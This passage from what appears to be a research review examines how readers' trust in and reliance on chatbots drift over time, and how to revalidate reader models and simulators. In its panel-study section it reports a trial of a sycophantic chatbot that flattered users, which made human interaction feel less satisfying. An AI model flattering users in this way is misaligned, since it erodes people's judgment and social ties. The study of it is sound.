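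The persuasion test ran in June 2026 with 7,996 new readers. Each read five paragraphs, one of them an off-topic control, and rated their agreement with a related political proposition from 0 to 100 before and after each paragraph. The AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers 1.41 points further toward the writer's position than the human ones did. In a separate test, 802 readers played a game in which they could give some of a 20p stake to a paragraph's writer in the hope of getting money back. They gave AI-assisted writers 1.56p more.

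Both advantages depended on how much the AI had changed the impression a paragraph made. AI-assisted paragraphs were 2.87 points more persuasive than the human ones in the pairs with the largest changes, but there was no clear difference in the pairs with the smallest. Röttger and colleagues take this as a sign that the changed impressions cause the extra persuasion. But they also found that AI changes the impression most when the original writing is weak, so some of the advantage in the pairs with the largest changes may come from comparing the AI with weaker writers.

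In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) asked a much smaller and more expert group, 20 researchers in natural language processing, to compare passages from 2022 papers with versions that GPT-3.5 had polished. Two researchers judged each of the 200 pairs. The group preferred the polished versions for clarity and, less strongly, for excitement. It preferred them only slightly for authenticity and had no clear preference on trustworthiness, where individuals disagreed a good deal.

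Miletić and Falk interviewed five of the researchers afterwards. Most had tried to guess which passage involved AI, though they weren't very sure of their guesses. They generally spoke negatively about AI writing, but the preferences of the whole group do not match these opinions. Only five people were interviewed, so the ones who criticised AI writing may simply have been those who preferred the originals. But the same person could also prefer polished prose when unsure whether AI was involved and rate it lower once sure that it was. If so, their preferences would shift as they got better at recognising AI writing, even if their taste stayed the same.

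None of these studies measures exactly what a reader model would need. The disclosure studies measured readers' views of authors and of the quality of creative writing, not whether readers believed a claim. The persuasion test measured changes of opinion, but Röttger and colleagues note that readers might respond differently if they knew about the AI.

### A changing mix of readers

A calculation with invented numbers shows how better recognition could make a reader model inaccurate. Suppose a chatbot writes an article claiming that a new bus lane will cut traffic. Readers who recognize the article as AI-written accept the claim 30% of the time, and the others accept it 50% of the time. If a share s of readers recognize it, then

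average acceptance = s · 0.30 + (1 − s) · 0.50.

Average acceptance of the article falls from 46% to 38% as the share of readers who recognise it as AI-written rises from 20% to 60%. A model fitted at the start would then overestimate acceptance by 8 percentage points, even though readers who recognise the article and readers who don't each respond as before. If the model's guarantee allowed an error of 5 points, the guarantee would no longer hold once more than 45% of readers recognised the article.

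Whether this is a change in the mix of readers or response drift depends on how the model groups people. If readers who recognise AI text are a separate group, only the proportions p(r) have changed. If the model groups readers only by age and education, the response m(r) has changed, because a typical forty-year-old graduate now responds differently to the same article.

A model that includes recognition is therefore easier to keep up to date, but it requires an estimate of how many readers have the skill. Asking readers whether they have it won't work, because the poor detectors were so confident. Estimating the number would require a short test on texts of known origin, including articles from current chatbots, because a reader who recognises GPT-4o's writing every time may miss o1-pro's.

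The rates within each group may not stay at 30% and 50% either. Suppose by the time 60% of readers recognize the article as AI-written, those readers have also become more relaxed about AI and accept the article's claim 45% of the time. Average acceptance is then 47%, almost the same as at the start. An operator who tracked only the average would conclude nothing had changed. But the model would be wrong about how many readers recognize AI text and how they respond to it, and its predictions would fail for any audience with a different mix, such as professional editors.

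### The lack of a repeated experiment

No published study appears to have given the same texts to comparable readers in different years and reported how their responses changed. The evidence that exposure to AI-written text changes reading therefore comes from comparing different people at one time, or the same people within a single session. It supports the idea that readers' responses could drift over the years, but it gives no yearly rate.

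The 16 experiments on creative writing ran from March 2023 to June 2024, long enough for some change to show. But the researchers altered the samples and how they presented them between experiments, so a difference between early and late results could have other causes. Michigan Ross says it is an open question whether the penalty will persist, shrink or reverse as AI writing becomes more common.

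Röttger and colleagues came closer by having readers answer the same 29 questions in June and July 2025 and again in December 2025 and January 2026. Of the 2,543 readers in the second round, 1,469 had also taken part in the first. However, the second round used new paragraphs by new writers, and the chatbots worked only from bullet points. AI assistance exaggerated writers' opinions more in the second round, but in the first round the exaggeration had already been largest when chatbots worked from bullet points. Comparing the two rounds directly would therefore give little evidence of whether readers had changed.

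In the second round, the researchers used a reader model about five months after collecting its data. They had fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the summer ratings to predict how strongly readers would think a writer agreed or disagreed with a proposition. On a held-out test set, its predictions were off by an average of about 6 points out of 100. In the winter, the researchers had a chatbot write ten versions of each paragraph. They then used the reader model, and a second model that estimated how the writer's own paragraph would come across, to pick the version that exaggerated the writer's opinion least. Judging by the winter readers' ratings, this cut the exaggeration from 7.4 points to 3.4.

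So a model of summer readers was still good enough to choose between drafts in winter. That is encouraging, but as with the Stanford simulations, a good ranking is not enough for a guarantee. If the winter readers had rated every paragraph 5 points more extreme than the summer readers would have, the model could have made the same choices while its predictions got worse.

A better test would be fairly easy to set up with this study's materials. For the persuasion test, Röttger and colleagues used 800 paragraphs that other readers had already rated in 2025. Every June, researchers could show the same paragraphs to a new sample of British adults, ask the same questions about agreement, and then ask who or what had written each one. The texts would stay the same, so changes in the chatbots could not explain a change in agreement. The answers about authorship would show how much of any change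 came from more people recognizing AI text and how much came from those people responding to it differently.

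## Trust and reliance followed over weeks, months and a year

Surveying a new sample of readers every year would show whether the public as a whole had changed, but to learn whether the people who changed were the ones who used AI most, researchers need a panel, a group of people they question repeatedly. Panels of chatbot users now cover periods from five days to about a year. Most measure trust, closeness and willingness to take advice rather than belief in a particular text, but these attitudes influence what someone does with an answer. The woman who stopped phoning her pharmacist, for example, had come to rely on the assistant without learning anything new about medicine.

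Panel results can be misleading when people drop out, because those who leave may be the ones who liked the chatbot least. Panels also need a comparison group, since people's answers can shift over a few weeks for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Closeness and advice in the first weeks

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. Of the 1,107 who completed the first session, 999 completed all five, and the analysis covers 992. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions. The control version kept nothing from one day to the next. The memory version received summaries of the person's earlier conversations. The survey version received a profile that a language model had written from a long questionnaire the person filled in beforehand. A change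 that appears equally in all three groups can't be due to personalization.

Most of the changes were of this kind. On average, people's sense of closeness to the chatbot rose by about 0.15 points per session, and their ratings of its competence and usefulness rose by about 0.14 each. They also described their conversations as more intimate from day to day and became more willing to take the chatbot's advice. None of the increases in closeness, competence or usefulness was clearly faster with a personalized version. Ratings of how appropriate the answers were didn't change, so people weren't simply rating everything higher as the week went on.

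Personalization had narrower effects. After the first session, people using either personalized version were less inclined than the control group to take the AI's advice, by 0.34 points with the memory version and 0.39 with the survey version. The memory version had nothing to remember yet, so Akbulut and colleagues suspect that the instructions they gave both personalized versions put people off. The survey group later partly caught up. The memory version also led people to share more personal details, with the number in their messages rising by about 0.25 per session, compared with 0.16 in the control group.

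The survey version also seems to have protected people's willingness to ask other people for advice. After five days, its users were 0.30 points more comfortable asking a human expert than the control group, whose comfort with human advisers had declined. The researchers planned this comparison in advance and corrected it for the number of tests. They did not do so for the results on advice-taking and personal details, so those are more tentative.

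This trial had no group without a chatbot, so the effect attributed to repetition also includes the effects of anything else that changed during the five days, such as the daily change of topic. The analysis also fitted a straight line through the sessions, so it can't show whether the growth was already slowing. Growth would have to slow at some point, because at 0.15 points per session, average closeness would climb from about 4.2 in the middle of the study to above 8 after another month of daily use.

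*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer trial that included a group without a chatbot. The trial lasted three weeks and had 1,364 American participants. Those with a chatbot talked to it every other day about personal matters. One chatbot was sycophantic, meaning it affirmed whatever the person thought. Another stayed neutral, and a third challenged people's views. All three had the same instructions on tone and style.

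People felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic and neutral chatbots over the three weeks, and the increase was steeper with the sycophantic one. The chatbots kept no memory between conversations, so these participants, like the control group in the five-day trial, grew closer to a chatbot that had no background information about them. Other reactions, such as how good people felt after the conversations and how certain they were of their views, stayed flat or declined slightly.

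The preference for AI advice followed a different course. Each week, participants rated how inclined they were to seek personal advice from the chatbot and, separately, from close friends and family. On a seven-point scale, they favored people over the chatbot by 0.37 points less when the chatbot was sycophantic than when it was neutral. This difference appeared early and lasted all three weeks. A reader model validated after the first week would have reflected most of it, whereas one validated before the first conversation would have reflected none of it.

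The sycophantic group also ended up less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 in the neutral group), although they spent as much time with other people. All these effects are small. They come from comparing one chatbot with another, so they measure the effect of flattery rather than the effect of using a chatbot.

Outside a trial, people choose their own chatbots. In a separate study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Real users may therefore be exposed to more flattery than participants in a trial with equal groups. If so, a forecaster who used the trial's average effect would underestimate the change.

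### A new chatbot and old expectations

The early weeks don't always bring a steady rise. *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) recruited people who already used the AI companion apps Replika or Character.AI. Once a week for four weeks, they talked to a plain chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, then answered the same questions they had earlier answered about their own companion.

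In the first week, participants rated the new chatbot's intelligence almost the same as their own companion's. The rating was 0.81 points lower in the second week, 0.48 lower in the third and 0.24 lower in the fourth. Most of the other 21 measures, including attachment, also dipped in the second week and then recovered. Hwang and colleagues found that participants' opinion of their own companion strongly predicted their opinion of the new chatbot, so participants seem to have brought their expectations with them. This means a reader's first response to a new assistant depends partly on the assistants they used before, and the new assistant's operator has no record of that history.

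However, the dip has other possible explanations. From the second session on, the chatbot received the transcripts of earlier conversations, so people were no longer rating quite the same thing. The number of participants also fell from 110 to 95, 91 and finally 84. If the most disappointed people left, the average would have recovered even without anyone changing their mind.

Hwang and colleagues extended a parabola fitted to the ratings and predicted that, after two to four more sessions, most ratings of the new, plain chatbot would match those of people's own companions. A parabola that has turned upward keeps rising faster, so the same curve would soon put the chatbot far above the companions people had chosen. The data from the four sessions support a dip and a partial recovery, but they can't show where the ratings would settle.

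### Agreement with the AI and judgment without it

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring whether people accept what a chatbot claims, which is different from feeling close to it. The researchers recruited 105 adults in the United States and Britain for three sessions, two weeks apart. In each session, people judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. They then discussed the items with a chatbot that used GPT-4o and web search, judged them again, and judged new items on their own. Twenty-eight people dropped out and the researchers excluded ten more for failing attention checks, which left 67.

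The chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average while it was available. People also came to agree with it more. The researchers searched the conversations for phrases such as "you're right" and "that makes sense," and by this measure agreement reached 28.5% in the fourth week. The paper gives the starting value as 20.9% in its results but 23.0% in a figure caption and the discussion, so the rise was either 7.6 or 5.5 points. The statistical tests, which accompany the lower starting value, show a clear increase in the first two weeks, but the change from the second week to the fourth could be chance.

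The chatbot's side of the conversation also changed. By the same kind of count, its questions to people fell from 36% to about 25% in the first two weeks. People who hear fewer questions and more claims have more to agree with, so some of the rise may not be response drift.

Before the study, the researchers tested the chatbot on 55 news items and removed the six it got wrong, leaving only items it had classified correctly. Participants' growing agreement with it was therefore reasonable and doesn't mean they became gullible. For a guarantee about medical answers, it matters more whether people also become more likely to accept a wrong answer, which this study could not test. The five-day trial came slightly closer because it ended with a task in which an AI made some impossible suggestions. But participants did the task only once, so the trial can't show whether five days of conversation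 changed how many they accepted.

Rani and colleagues measured whether people got better at judging news by themselves and found that they didn't. Before any help, accuracy was 6.8 points lower at the start of the fourth-week session than at the start of the first (95% confidence interval from 15.3 points lower to 1.7 points higher). On new items that people judged right after talking to the chatbot, accuracy fell by 15.3 points over the four weeks, almost entirely because they missed more fakes.

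The decline was not as large at the start of a session, two weeks after the last conversation, so the chatbot probably had not done lasting harm to people's judgment. Rani and colleagues suggest that people were either tired by the end of a session or still relying on the chatbot in the minutes after using it. A group that did the same tasks without AI would have helped to separate these explanations, but the study had none.

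The average also hides people who moved in opposite directions. The researchers used written comments to sort the 67 participants into five groups. Eighteen had grown more confident in the AI, 14 had become more passive, and eight had become more skeptical. The other two groups, 27 people who either worked closely with the AI or kept their distance from it, had changed less. A reader model that shifted everyone by the average amount would move the skeptics the wrong way. The sorting is shaky, though, because the paper quotes one participant, in the same words, as an example of both growing skepticism and growing dependence.

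Few other studies combine repeated use with a test of unaided judgment. In *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, de Jong (2026) argues that most research on reliance measures its effects within a single session. The paper cites several studies of repeated use, whose participants include chess players and logistics staff. In de Jong's view, these studies examine whether people rely on AI appropriately but don't settle whether people keep the ability to judge without it.

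### Trust in different things

A small study at a German university suggests that trust in AI involves several attitudes that can move in different directions, though surveys often treat it as one. For *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff three times over about six months. The table shows some of their answers, with ratings averaged on a scale from 1 to 8.

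| | First survey (21 people) | Second (36) | Third (23) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI daily | 52% | 64% | 96% |
| AI is reliable | 4.1 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Data are safe with AI | 5.9 | 5.5 | 4.9 |
| Using AI at work is not cheating | 57% | 69% | 70% |
| Using AI for a thesis is cheating | 67% | 39% | 70% |

People came to see AI as more reliable and then their view levelled off, while their confidence in data safety kept falling. If these changes are real, a reader model with a single trust score would get at least one of them wrong. The two attitudes also affect different behavior. Someone's view of reliability influences whether they believe an answer about a medicine, and their view of data safety influences whether they tell the chatbot which other medicines they take. If they don't tell it, the answer may leave out an interaction and mislead them.

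But the group changed across the three surveys, as some people left, others joined, and the share of students rose from 43% to 61%. In the first survey, 14 of 21 people called it cheating to use AI for a thesis, and in the second, 14 of 36 did. If the original 21 had all stayed and none of the 15 newcomers had called it cheating, the percentage would have fallen this much without anyone changing their mind.

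Hümmer and colleagues did not test whether any of the changes were larger than chance would produce. I made a rough calculation from their averages and standard deviations, treating the surveys as separate samples. Between the first and third surveys, perceived reliability rose by 0.8 points, with a margin of error of about 0.8, and perceived data safety fell by 1.0, with a margin of about 1.2, so the true change in either could be close to zero.

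The larger trials give firmer evidence that trust has separate parts. In one trial, perceived competence rose over five days while perceived appropriateness stayed level. In the other, people came to feel more understood by a chatbot over three weeks without becoming more certain of their views. Neither trial measured views on data safety or cheating, so a larger panel is still needed to confirm the German results on those topics.

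### A year with AI companions

The longest panel covers users of Character.AI, where people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, friends, partners or therapists. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American users between September 2024 and September 2025. Of these, 439 later completed a second survey, an average of 362.5 days after the first.

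Of those 439 people, 108 had stopped. The paper describes them in one place as no longer using chatbots and in another as no longer using Character.AI. Someone who had moved to another company's chatbot would fit only the second description and would still be accumulating exposure.

Among people who returned, habits were fairly persistent. Zhang and colleagues measured "interaction intensity", meaning how far chatbots had become part of someone's everyday life. Someone who scored one standard deviation above average in the first survey was still about 0.43 standard deviations above it a year later, holding the other measured characteristics constant. Intense use also predicted more companionship and more sharing of personal thoughts a year later, but how much people confided in chatbots at the start was a weak predictor of how intensely they would use them later. How much people use chatbots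 now is therefore the first thing to check when forecasting who will be most attached next year.

How people described their relationship with chatbots seems to have changed too. Among the 331 who kept using them, the number whose description suggested companionship rose from 173 to 217. However, more people also gave descriptions that fitted several kinds of use, and a longer description is more likely to mention companionship. The share who specifically described a supportive companion rose only from 40.2% to 42.3%. Answers to the multiple-choice question about companionship can't be compared because the researchers changed the question between the surveys.

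Almost two thirds of the original 1,182 users did not return for the follow-up. Of the original group, 28% were known to be still using the chatbots and 9% were known to have quit. The share still using them could therefore be anywhere from 28%, if everyone who was lost had stopped, to 91%, if nobody had. The figure of one in four quitting applies only to those who returned.

Most of the losses occurred because about 60% of the original participants were no longer active on Prolific, the website through which the researchers had recruited them. But the losses weren't random, since an increase of one standard deviation in intensity at the start reduced the odds of returning by more than a third. Among those who returned, the same increase nearly doubled the odds that they were still using chatbots. The panel therefore lost many of the people most likely to have continued, and the true share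 of quitters is probably below one in four.

Zhang and colleagues adjusted for dropout with a Heckman correction, which models who returns and uses that to correct the other estimates. The correction works best with a variable that affects whether people return but not how they use chatbots. One candidate is the number of tasks a person had already completed on Prolific, which strongly predicted returning. Even so, the method can't fully correct for people who left for reasons the first survey didn't capture.

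The shorter panels lost fewer people. Dropout was about 10% over five days in the personalization trial, with no clear difference between its three groups. Over four weeks it was 24% among the companion users and 27% in the misinformation study, before exclusions. Researchers who followed readers for several years would have to plan for much heavier losses, for example by adding new members each year and asking people who leave why they did.

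The companion study also had no comparison group, and the researchers couldn't see what Character.AI had changed in its chatbots during the year. People who stayed heavily engaged tended to report lower well-being and less time with others in person. But the study measured time with others in the same survey as later well-being and chatbot use, so it doesn't establish which came first.

### Delegation in Claude's usage logs

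Company logs cover far more people than any panel. Anthropic's *Economic Index* is a series of reports on how people use the company's chatbot, Claude. Claude classifies sampled conversations as automated if the user hands over a task, such as translating a text, and as augmented if the user learns something, works through a task with Claude or gets feedback on their own work.

The table gives the split on Claude's website and apps, using figures from Anthropic, Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) and PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is widening*. The September 2025 values follow from the changes given in Anthropic's next report, which used November data.

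| | Augmented | Automated |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 57% | – |
| September 2025 report | 47% | 49% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% |
| February 2026 | 53% | – |

Anthropic's September 2025 report also noted that the share of conversations in which people delegated a complete task had risen from 27% to 39%, and it described users as entrusting Claude with more autonomy. By November, half of the decline in augmented use, where people work with Claude on a task, had reversed. The September figures were therefore a poor basis for predicting that delegation would keep growing.

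Several things were changing at the time of the reversal, so greater caution is only one possible explanation. Anthropic had thought the earlier rise in automation might reflect both better models and users' greater familiarity with them. For November, it pointed to new product features, such as file creation, which give people different things to do with Claude regardless of how much they trust it.

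The mix of users also changed. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) describes a wave of new sign-ups from around February that brought in more casual users. Suppose, hypothetically, that experienced users delegate in 50% of their conversations and newcomers in 40%. If newcomers' share of all conversations grows from a tenth to a half, the overall rate falls from 49% to 45% without any user changing their habits. That is the same fall as in the real data between September and November.

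According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*, programming was also shifting from the website to the API, the interface through which other software calls Claude. If programmers delegate more than others, their departure would make the website's remaining users look more hands-on.

Following users from the month they signed up would help, but it would not fully separate these causes. Suppose delegation depends on how long someone has used Claude, on the calendar date (which stands for the current model and features), and on when they joined (which stands for the kind of person they are). In the simplest case,

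delegation = a · (time since joining) + b · (date) + c · (joining date).

Time since joining is the date minus the joining date, so raising the coefficients on time since joining and joining date by any amount, while lowering the coefficient on date by the same amount, leaves the predictions unchanged. The same logs could come from users who learn to delegate or from users who learn nothing but get better models each month. Statisticians call this the age–period–cohort problem, and more data of the same kind doesn't solve it.

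Sudden changes are easier to interpret than gradual ones. If both existing and new users began delegating more in the week of a new release, the release would be the likely cause. Anthropic could also give a new model to a random half of its users a month before the rest. The difference between the halves would show the new model's effect, and the trend among users still on the old model would show what changed without it.

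The reports' one comparison by experience found that the longer people have used Claude, the better their results, according to The Decoder. PPC Land puts the advantage of experienced users at 10%. People may well learn with practice, but those who got poor results may also have left within weeks, so that only the more successful remain among the experienced. The companion panel shows this kind of selection, since its lighter users were more likely to stop.

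Changes in measurement add to the difficulty. Automation in API traffic fell sharply in the February 2026 data, which PPC Land attributes to a shift in how workflows are classified. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) then introduced a higher sampling rate and a category that combines ordinary chats with those in Cowork, a separate Claude product. Later figures for that category would not be directly comparable with those in the table.

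The split is also only a loose measure of reliance. Someone can delegate a translation and then check every line, or work through a diagnosis step by step and believe all of it. Logs record the request, but the checking often happens elsewhere, such as in a call to a pharmacist.

### Changes that last and changes that reverse

The table arranges the main results by how they developed. The period is the time over which researchers observed the change.

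| What changed | Period | Course |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness, perceived competence and usefulness | 5 days | Rose |
| Feeling understood by a chatbot | 3 weeks | Rose |
| Preference for a sycophantic chatbot's advice | 3 weeks | Shifted early, then held |
| Expressed agreement with a chatbot | 4 weeks | Rose for two weeks, then no clear change |
| Companion users' ratings of a new chatbot | 4 weeks | Fell, then partly recovered |
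| Perceived reliability of AI | 6 months | Rose, then leveled off |
| Augmented share of Claude conversations | 13 months | Fell, then partly recovered |

The measures that only rose come from studies of three weeks or less. They might have leveled off in a longer study, because the longer series all flatten or reverse. But the longer series are weaker evidence, because their participants changed or the researchers didn't control the product, so this isn't strong evidence that closeness stops growing after a month.

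Randomized evidence on these attitudes seems to end at about three weeks. For the months after that, there is only the small German study, whose participants changed over time. The companion study covers a year but includes only two surveys, too few to detect a rise and fall between them, such as the one in the use of "delve." None of these panels followed people for two years, although ChatGPT has been available for almost four. None began before people's first contact with a chatbot either, so the largest change in trust may have happened before the first survey.

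The most serious gap for a reader model is that none of these studies gave the same people comparable false claims from a chatbot month after month and recorded how many they believed. As people feel closer to a chatbot or agree with it more, they may believe more of its false claims, but daily users also see more of its mistakes. Without such a test, it is uncertain whether m(r) for a medical assistant would rise or fall.

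## Language-model simulators tested against later surveys and changing beliefs

Following the same people for years is slow and expensive, so an operator might instead ask a language model how readers will respond next year. Lin (2025), in *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators*, a guide for psychologists, explains that a model can't reflect attitudes that changed after its training cutoff, the date of the latest text it learned from. Lin advises researchers who simulate views on time-sensitive topics to check explicitly that the simulation holds for the period they are studying.

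### Holding out later data

A temporal holdout tests a simulator on human data collected after the data used to build it. If the simulator runs on a language model, the test data must also be newer than that model's training cutoff.

Testing on surveys published after a language model was trained matters because the model can memorize published results. If a survey reported in 2019 that 62% of nurses distrusted automated dosing advice, a model trained in 2023 might give the right figure only because its training data included the report. It would look like a good simulator of nurses, but memorization would not help it predict the results of a 2026 survey.

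Memorization should make a simulator more accurate about surveys from before its training cutoff than about later ones, but so would real changes in people's answers. Testing the simulator on unpublished answers from before the cutoff could help separate the two explanations, because a simulator that relied on memorized results would do badly on these too, while one that was only out of date would predict them well.

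### Security practitioners from 2017 to 2025

Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, looked for this pattern among staff at security operations centers, the teams that watch an organization's computers for attacks. The SANS Institute regularly surveys these workers about staffing, tools and automation. The researchers used its surveys from 2017 to 2025, except 2020, when there was no report.

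Seven language models without internet access estimated, ten times for each year, the percentages that a group of practitioners would produce. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4, DeepSeek, Gemini Flash, two small Llama models and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers added GPT-3.5 Turbo because its cutoff was in 2021, so it could not have memorized the last four surveys.

The main measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P is the real distribution of answers, Q the simulated one and M the average of the two, then

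JSD = ½ Σ P · log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q · log(Q/M),

where the sums run over the possible answers. The divergence is zero when the distributions match, and the researchers reported 1 − JSD so that higher scores mean closer agreement.

Agreement was low for every model in every year and varied little. It was no better before the cutoffs than after them, so there was no sign that the models had memorized the surveys. But because the simulators were already inaccurate for 2018, we can't learn much from them about how quickly an accurate one would go out of date.

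A steady score doesn't prove that the models ignored the passage of time, either, because a model can follow changes in the real answers while staying wrong by the same amount. Better evidence is Giarimpampa and colleagues' observation that the simulated answers stayed largely the same from year to year while the practitioners' answers shifted. A direct test would compare the change in each simulated percentage with the change in the real one.

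The measure also penalizes errors about rare outcomes too lightly to support a safety guarantee. If a simulator predicted that an assistant misled 2% of readers and the true figure was 4%, the simulator would still score above 0.99 (using base-2 logarithms). The researchers saw a similar problem when they used the models to reproduce an earlier survey of 20 practitioners. The JSD-based scores looked good, but a chi-square measure, which penalizes errors about rare answers more heavily, showed large mismatches for most models.

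### Candidate favorability in 2024

Opinions of election candidates can change within weeks. Parikh, Cen and Podimata (2026), in *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, analyzed predictions that language models made almost daily during the 2024 US presidential campaign. The models predicted what percentage of voters would tell exit pollsters they had a favorable opinion of Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The researchers compared predictions from nine model versions, including versions of GPT and Claude, with five national polls from July to October. Training cutoffs matter less here because the models answered during the campaign, and an offline model can't have memorized a poll taken after its training.

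All nine overestimated Harris's favorability. The median prediction was about 60%, 10 to 15 points above the polling average, and GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o predicted well over 80%. Errors about Trump were mostly between 5 and 10 points, and their direction depended on the poll. Averaging the predictions over seven days did not remove the error about Harris.

Many models repeated the same number for days, and GPT-4o never changed its prediction for Trump. Versions with internet access changed their predictions more often but were not consistently more accurate, so access to recent news didn't make up for a poor estimate of what people thought.

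Parikh and colleagues suggest that the models were trained on less text about Harris because she became prominent more recently. If so, a reader model might have similar trouble with a newly released assistant, because people have written little about it. But the study covers only two candidates and doesn't test this explanation.

The comparison is imperfect because exit polls cover people who voted, whereas three of the five benchmark polls covered all adults. That difference could explain some of the error, but it is unlikely to explain a prediction above 80%. Five polls are also too few to show whether the predictions rose and fell with public opinion, so the study mainly shows that their level was wrong. Because the models predicted percentages for the whole electorate, the study doesn't test how well they simulate individual voters.

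### Missing years and future years

*AI-Augmented Surveys* (Kim and Lee, 2023) reported far smaller errors with an older and smaller language model, but on an easier task. It used the answers of 68,846 people to 3,699 questions from the General Social Survey between 1972 and 2021, reducing each answer to yes or no. The language model, Alpaca-7B, turned the wording of each question into a list of numbers. A smaller network then learned a profile of every respondent and every survey year, and combined these with the question's numbers to estimate the chance of a yes.

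To test the system, Kim and Lee hid about a tenth of the combinations of question and year. When the hidden year fell between two years with data on the same question, the predicted percentage was off by 3.4 points on average. The error was 4.6 points for years before the first data on a question and 4.9 points for years after the last. Predictions for years eight or more from the nearest data were only slightly worse than those for nearby years.

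Kim and Lee's system had learned from other answers given in the later years it predicted, so what they call forecasting was not a temporal holdout. For example, if it had to predict support for same-sex marriage in 2018 without any 2018 answers to that question, it would still have learned from the same people's answers to other questions that year, which would reflect any general move toward liberal views. An operator predicting next year's readers has no answers from them. To imitate this, Kim and Lee would have had to hide every answer from the most recent surveys.

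Another of their tests suggests how much the respondents' other answers mattered. The system ranked a randomly chosen yes above a randomly chosen no about 86% of the time. This fell only to 85% when the researchers scrambled the year profiles, but to 72% when they scrambled the respondent profiles. Most of the system's information about a particular year therefore probably came from that year's respondents. The researchers also tried removing whole groups of related questions, which gave an average error of 5.3 points. The system therefore didn't depend on near-duplicates of the hidden question, though it still had other answers from the same year.

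A separate trend line for each question did about as well overall, with an average error of 3.0 points against 3.8 for the language-model system. The system did better on questions that had rarely appeared in the survey or when the nearest data were at least three years away. A trend line also needs at least two years of data, and it can fail badly when a trend reverses, as with "delve".

The most useful result for revalidation is Kim and Lee's comparison of surveys of people. They matched questions in the General Social Survey with similar ones from other pollsters and found that results from the same year differed by 11.2 points on average. An operator who validated a reader model with one survey and checked it a year later with another could easily mistake a difference in method for drift.

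### Belief updates with real and simulated starting points

Surveys of existing opinions don't show how people respond to a text. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) had 391 people in Britain rate their agreement with a statement on a five-point scale, read three Reddit comments about it and rate their agreement again. Each person did this for universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs.

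Six language models then simulated every participant's second rating. They received the comments and the participant's first rating, familiarity with the topic, background and personality details. For five of the models, the average second rating didn't clearly differ from the human average. Llama 3.3 70B's average was 0.12 points too low. Errors for individual participants were much larger, ranging from 0.64 points for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.90 for Llama, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average.

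The good averages depended on the real first ratings. When the models had to predict these from the other details, they produced too few strong opinions, and the second ratings based on those predictions were clearly wrong for all six models. When Pohl and colleagues gave three of the models the real first ratings but left out background and personality, accuracy didn't consistently get worse.

People often kept their opinion, so their first rating largely predicts their second. A fair benchmark would be a forecast that nobody changes their mind, whose average error equals the average size of the real changes. The simulated participants changed their ratings more often than the real ones, but by smaller amounts. The models' rankings of how convincing the comments were also had almost no relation to the human rankings.

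The simulators' answers sometimes changed with wording that made no clear difference to people. For each statement, half the participants saw a negated version. With Gemini 3 Flash, simulated support for basic income fell by 0.54 points after the comments when the statement favored it, but by only 0.05 points when the statement opposed it. Real participants' support fell by similar amounts (0.43 and 0.36 points).

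For a medical assistant, the starting point would include how much readers already trust it. Related attitudes can change within days, as they did in the panels of chatbot users. An operator would therefore have to keep measuring readers' trust, even if readers with a given level of trust continued to respond to answers in the same way.

### Errors over repeated updates

Simulations of online debates usually run for several rounds, and each simulated person's opinion after one round is the starting point for the next. Pohl and colleagues warn that errors may build up over these rounds, which they call simulation drift. The models' accuracy depends on realistic starting opinions, so it would fall as the simulated opinions became less realistic. The experiment covered only one update, so the researchers didn't measure how fast this would happen.

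A simple formula shows what the speed depends on. Let eₙ be the simulator's average error after n updates. If each update adds a bias b and carries over a share a of the existing error, then

eₙ₊₁ = a · eₙ + b.

The table shows the error for a hypothetical simulator that adds half a point at each update on a 100-point scale of trust.

| Share of error carried over | After 1 update | After 10 | After 50 |
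|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5 | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| 100% | 0.5 | 5.0 | 25 |
| 102% | 0.5 | 5.5 | 42 |

The first row describes opinions that tend to return to a usual level, so old errors fade. The last row describes opinions that reinforce themselves. For example, people who trust an assistant more may check it less, notice fewer of its mistakes and trust it even more. A test of only one update can't distinguish these cases.

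A bias this small could also go undetected. Judging by the p-values that Pohl and colleagues report, the margin of error on each model's average was about 0.06 points on the five-point scale, or 1.5 points out of 100, which is three times the bias in the table. An operator who simulated a year of weekly use would therefore need to periodically reset the simulated readers' trust to match fresh human measurements.

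### Replacing an old simulator with a newer model

Switching a simulator to a newer language model gives it a later cutoff, but may not make it better at predicting people. Developers first train a base model to continue text, then post-train it to follow instructions or to reason step by step toward correct answers. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, found that post-training makes models worse at predicting people.

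The researchers compared base models with their post-trained versions on Psych-201, a successor to the data behind Centaur. It contains about 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants in psychology experiments. In almost every direct comparison, the base model gave more probability to what people had done. The average gap was 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models. These gaps are small but have been growing. In Alibaba's Qwen family, the gap rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

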